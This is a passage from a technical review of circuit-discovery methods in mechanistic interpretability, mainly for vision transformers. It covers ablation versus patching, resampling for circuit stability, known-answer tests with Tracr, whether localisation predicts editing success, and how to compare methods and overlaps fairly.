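|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Cs first | 0.655 | 0.704 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Alternating | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| Random | 0.866 | 0.895 | 0.823 | 0.716 |

The baseline does better in every comparison by ablation, and the joint search does better in every comparison by patching, so a study that used only one test would have found a clear winner. Li and colleagues explain that the two tests can give different results because ablation may weaken a response just by disrupting the model, while patching can change a response that other heads would have preserved after an ablation.

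All of these comparisons come from language models, and no one seems to have varied all six of Miller and colleagues' choices on a circuit in a vision transformer. The closest evidence is narrower. For example, Parodi and colleagues found that register tokens look essential when they are zeroed but not when they are replaced with averages. There is little reason to expect vision transformers to be less sensitive to these choices, since they use the same components and researchers have even more ways to corrupt an image than a sentence.

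### What resampling the images shows

A circuit also depends on which images the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's score as an estimate with a margin of error. They calculated exact mediation scores for every connection in GPT-2 small and found that the scores varied widely between sentences, even within a single task. Approximating the scores with gradients added further error.

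Small differences between average scores are unreliable. Suppose head A's true average recovered fraction is 0.10 and head B's is 0.09, and each varies independently between images with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 50 images, B will outrank A in about 43% of samples. If the cut-off falls between the two heads, which one the researcher selects depends largely on chance.

Without collecting more images, researchers can measure how much a selection depends on the particular images used. They draw 50 images at random from the original 50, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and about 18 don't appear. They rerun the whole selection on the new sample, repeat both steps many times, and count how often each component is selected. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times per experiment with language data. They found highly unstable circuits with every method they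 tried, and recommend that researchers routinely report the results of such tests.

Anani and colleagues turned resampling into a selection rule and applied it to vision models. Their procedure for one class is:

1. Start with 50 images of the class and delete each with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20.
2. Run any circuit-finding method on the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
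4. Keep a component only if it is reliably selected in more than 95% of runs.

They prove that the resulting decisions cannot change, with 99.9% confidence, if someone makes a limited number of changes to the original images. The number is

log(1.5 − required share of runs) ÷ log(deletion probability), rounded down

which here is log(0.55) ÷ log(0.6) = 1.17, or one change. Adding, removing or swapping one image out of 50 is a modest change. Deleting 99% of the images each time would extend the guarantee to 59 changes, but with 50 images most runs would then have none left. With 1,000 images per class this stricter version worked well in ResNet-101.

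The benefit of stable circuits was much smaller in vision transformers. In ResNet-101, their peak accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 95%, compared with 83% for circuits from a single run. In ViT-B/16, where the components were 9,216 output channels of the feed-forward blocks, the peak accuracies differed by at most about two points. Both figures for ordinary photographs come from the same images that Anani and colleagues used to find the circuits, so neither shows how well the circuits work on new images.

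They also repeated the procedure 40 times with new random deletions and got almost identical circuits, with an average overlap of 0.97. Every repetition used the same 50 starting images, though, so this shows only that 1,000 runs are enough to get a consistent result from those images. In a harder test, which repeated the search on different sets of images, the stable circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where both varied a great deal.

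Their scoring methods need little extra computation. Each image's scores can be saved and reused, so 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one. Vi-CD can't reuse scores, because each decision depends on the connections it has already removed. At 1,000 images per second, 1,000 searches, each with 40% of its 128 images, would take about 29 hours per class.

Resampling measures only how much a result depends on the particular images drawn. If every zebra in the collection stands on grass, every resample will contain grass too, and a head that detects grass may be selected every time. A faulty method can also be stable. For example, a method that always chose the first ten heads in the model would give the same result on every resample.

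Instability does not prove that a method is faulty, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for copying a token that had appeared earlier in the text, varying how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each circuit worked about as well on the other kinds of token, so the differences may not reflect different copying mechanisms. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough on their own to give at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

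The overlap between two circuits is a poor measure of whether they do the same thing. Vi-CD's circuits for one class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8 between samples, and Żukowska and colleagues suggest thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single true one. They also use overlap to compare classes, but sharing many connections doesn't show that the circuit for one breed of corgi would recognise the other. Testing each circuit on the other breed's images would show whether it does.

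### Tests with a known answer

The most direct way to judge a method is to try it on a model whose circuit is known. Miller and colleagues used Tracr, which converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. An earlier study had found that none of three circuit-finding methods fully recovered this model's circuit.

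The apparent errors came more from the answer key than from the methods. One connection in the model carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. The answer key included this connection, but the methods used activations from other inputs, so they could not detect it. Once Miller and colleagues removed it from the key and made all three methods score connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

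The same ambiguity would arise in a vision transformer, where position embeddings are identical for every image. A head that depends only on those embeddings would belong to the circuit under zero ablation but might not under patching. So even for a planted circuit, the correct set of components depends on how activations are replaced.

To check that their tests could detect a difference between circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues created one. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The tests detected this difference, which makes the researchers' finding of no difference between rare and common tokens more credible.

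The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a shared set of language models and tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on the benchmark's circuit tests. The true circuits of ordinary trained models are unknown, and only one model in the benchmark has a planted circuit, so the benchmark mostly measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. A high rank mainly shows that a method does well on faithfulness, which has all the sensitivities described above.

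A model with randomised weights provides a weaker kind of known answer, because it has not learned to recognise zebras. If a method finds an equally convincing "zebra circuit" there, it is responding to something other than learning. The depth probes described earlier included this control. For circuits, the experimenter should rerun the entire procedure on the randomised model, including the choice of cut-off. Finding an equally convincing circuit would be strong evidence against the method, but not finding one would show only that the method responds to training in some way.

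Vision transformers seem to have no counterpart to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and there seems to be no published test of localisation methods on a vision transformer with a planted circuit. Huang and Chang's counting images come closest, but they can test only a map of tokens, not a ranking of heads, because nobody knows which heads should do the counting.

### Does location predict what an edit will do?

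People who want to repair a model may care less about the true circuit than about where to intervene, and the place where a behaviour happens may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with methods that rewrite a fact in a language model by changing the weights of one layer. It measured how strongly restoring each layer recovered the fact and how well editing that layer worked, and found almost no relation between the two. The choice of layer to edit predicted success far better than where the fact appeared to be stored.

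One reply is that the link between localization and editing success depends on the edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues edited the components that look a fact up, rather than those with the largest effect on the output. Their edits held up better when the question took a different form and against attempts to retrain the model on the old fact. Hase and colleagues had also tried several kinds of edit, and found the link strongest, though still weak, when the edit most resembled the restoration experiment.

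A plausible reason for the difference is that writing a new fact only requires a strong enough signal somewhere on the way to the output, which many layers can provide, while removing an ability requires blocking the routes the model already uses. Location should therefore be more useful for ablation than for rewriting.

The evidence from vision transformers is about removal, and it is fairly encouraging. Besides the work on typographic attacks, the residual replacement study dealt with seven ImageNet classes that a ViT recognises partly by irrelevant clues, such as graffiti on freight cars. For each class, the researchers identified one feature for the clue from a single image and removed it. The model became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the clue:

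| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Ability to tell object from clue (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, which analyses all the training images | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature achieved about 80% of SpuFix's improvement. The published comparison doesn't include removing a random feature, but doing so would be unlikely to help as much with so little loss of accuracy.

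A successful edit doesn't show that the edited place is the only one that matters. Dyslexify and the label-free method of Liu and colleagues act on CLIP's later layers, but Żukowska and colleagues found that intervening only on connections in early layers also reduced the effect of typographic attacks. Information about the word has to travel through the network, so blocking it at any of several points can work. Finding one of these points is enough for an engineer, but explaining how the model reads requires finding all of them.

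### Comparing two methods

The mediation baseline for MAE-VQGAN is difficult to interpret because several things differed between the methods at once. A fair comparison keeps everything equal except the method for choosing components:

| Keep equal | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Units | A method that keeps whole heads gets many connections that a method selecting single connections has to earn |
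| Set size | A larger set may win because it is larger |
| Replacement value | The task itself changes, as with the position information in the Tracr model |
| Outcome | Ablation may favour one method and patching the other |
| Computing budget | One method may win because it could test more sets |
| Images for the final test | A search may learn the peculiarities of the images it has seen |
| Random comparison sets | The selection may win only because it comes from influential layers |

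Set size can have a large effect on the result. Li and colleagues took the 12 heads selected for strings with all the Cs first and patched them on strings with all the Bs first, which reproduced 0.958 of the shift. The one head selected for strings with all the Bs first reproduced 0.129 when patched on strings with all the Cs first. Because the sets differ in size, this comparison doesn't show that the first is more general. Testing both methods at every set size avoids this problem.

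Methods that use the same number of heads can need different amounts of compute to find them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison. The compute counted for each method should include every run of the model, including those used to choose cut-offs and checkpoints.

Random sets need to match the selection in size and in the number of heads from each layer. Suppose that removing a head from the last four layers of ViT-B/16 lowers accuracy by 2 points, and removing any other head lowers it by 0.2. Removing ten random heads from the whole model would lower accuracy by 8 points on average. Removing any ten heads from the last four layers would lower it by 20, so a method that picked heads at random from those layers would look two and a half times as good as chance. Random sets drawn from the same layers would also lower accuracy by 20 points, which would show that the method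 is no better than chance at choosing heads within those layers.

Li and colleagues tested whether heads selected with letter strings also mattered for ordinary language, using a task in which the model judged which of two claims more reports supported. Ablating eight of the selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, whereas ablating control sets of random heads, matched by size and layer, lowered it by 0.8. Ablating eight heads selected on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2 points, so the letter-string selection had missed much of what mattered for that task.

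Even a matched random set is at a disadvantage, because it was not found by a search. A search that tries many combinations will find one that looks good by luck. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their whole search 99 times with the labels of their strings shuffled. The result on the real labels was significant at the 0.01 level, the lowest that 99 repetitions can give. They could do this for only one of the four letter orders, because the others had too few different strings. Photographs do not have this limitation, so a researcher could shuffle which image of each pair counts as clean and run the selection again.

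### Comparing scores across tasks or models

A claim such as "reading text depends on fewer heads than recognising animals" needs further conditions, because the scores come from different images and different outputs. Dividing each score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts the scores on one scale but doesn't make them fully comparable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that unfaithfulness varied greatly between samples even when each sample had its own circuit of the same size. This variation came mostly from how the measure responded to the distribution of scores, and a worse value didn't mean that the circuit lacked important connections.

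The gaps should also be similar in size and large enough to measure. In OpenCLIP, printing "orange" in large letters changed the model's answer to "orange" 56.5% of the time, while "projectile" never succeeded. A recovered fraction for "projectile" would be mostly noise, because there is almost no effect to explain. Żukowska and colleagues sensibly looked for circuits only for 13 words that were effective attacks, so their results don't describe how the model treats words that fail as attacks.

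A comparison between models should use images that both models classify correctly and a corruption that is about equally damaging to both. The number of components in each model also matters, because a test that removes ten heads removes 7% of the heads in ViT-B/16 but only 1% of those in a decoder with 1,024 heads.

Overlaps need a correction for chance. If two circuits each contain a share *s* of the components, chosen at random, their expected overlap is about

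*s* ÷ (2 − *s*)

The overlap expected by chance between two circuits is 0.05 if each contains 10% of the components, 0.33 if each contains half and 0.54 if each contains 70%. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that two small circuits are similar, but no evidence that two very large ones are. The residual replacement study subtracts the overlap expected by chance when it compares the features used for different images.

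The best evidence that two tasks share components comes from selecting components on one task and testing the same ones on the other. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) used mediation to find heads that help vision-language models match pictures by an abstract relation, such as small-large-small, instead of by the objects in them. Ablating these heads also reduced performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, more than ablating random heads did. Heads that the model needs for every task would pass this test too, so showing that the heads are specific to relations also requires testing them on a task that doesn't involve relations.

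A valid comparison also has to have the models answer in the same way. When Minegishi and colleagues let the models reason step by step before answering, the models reached the relational answer without depending on those heads. Two studies could therefore use the same model and pictures and still locate the task in different places because only one asked for an immediate answer.
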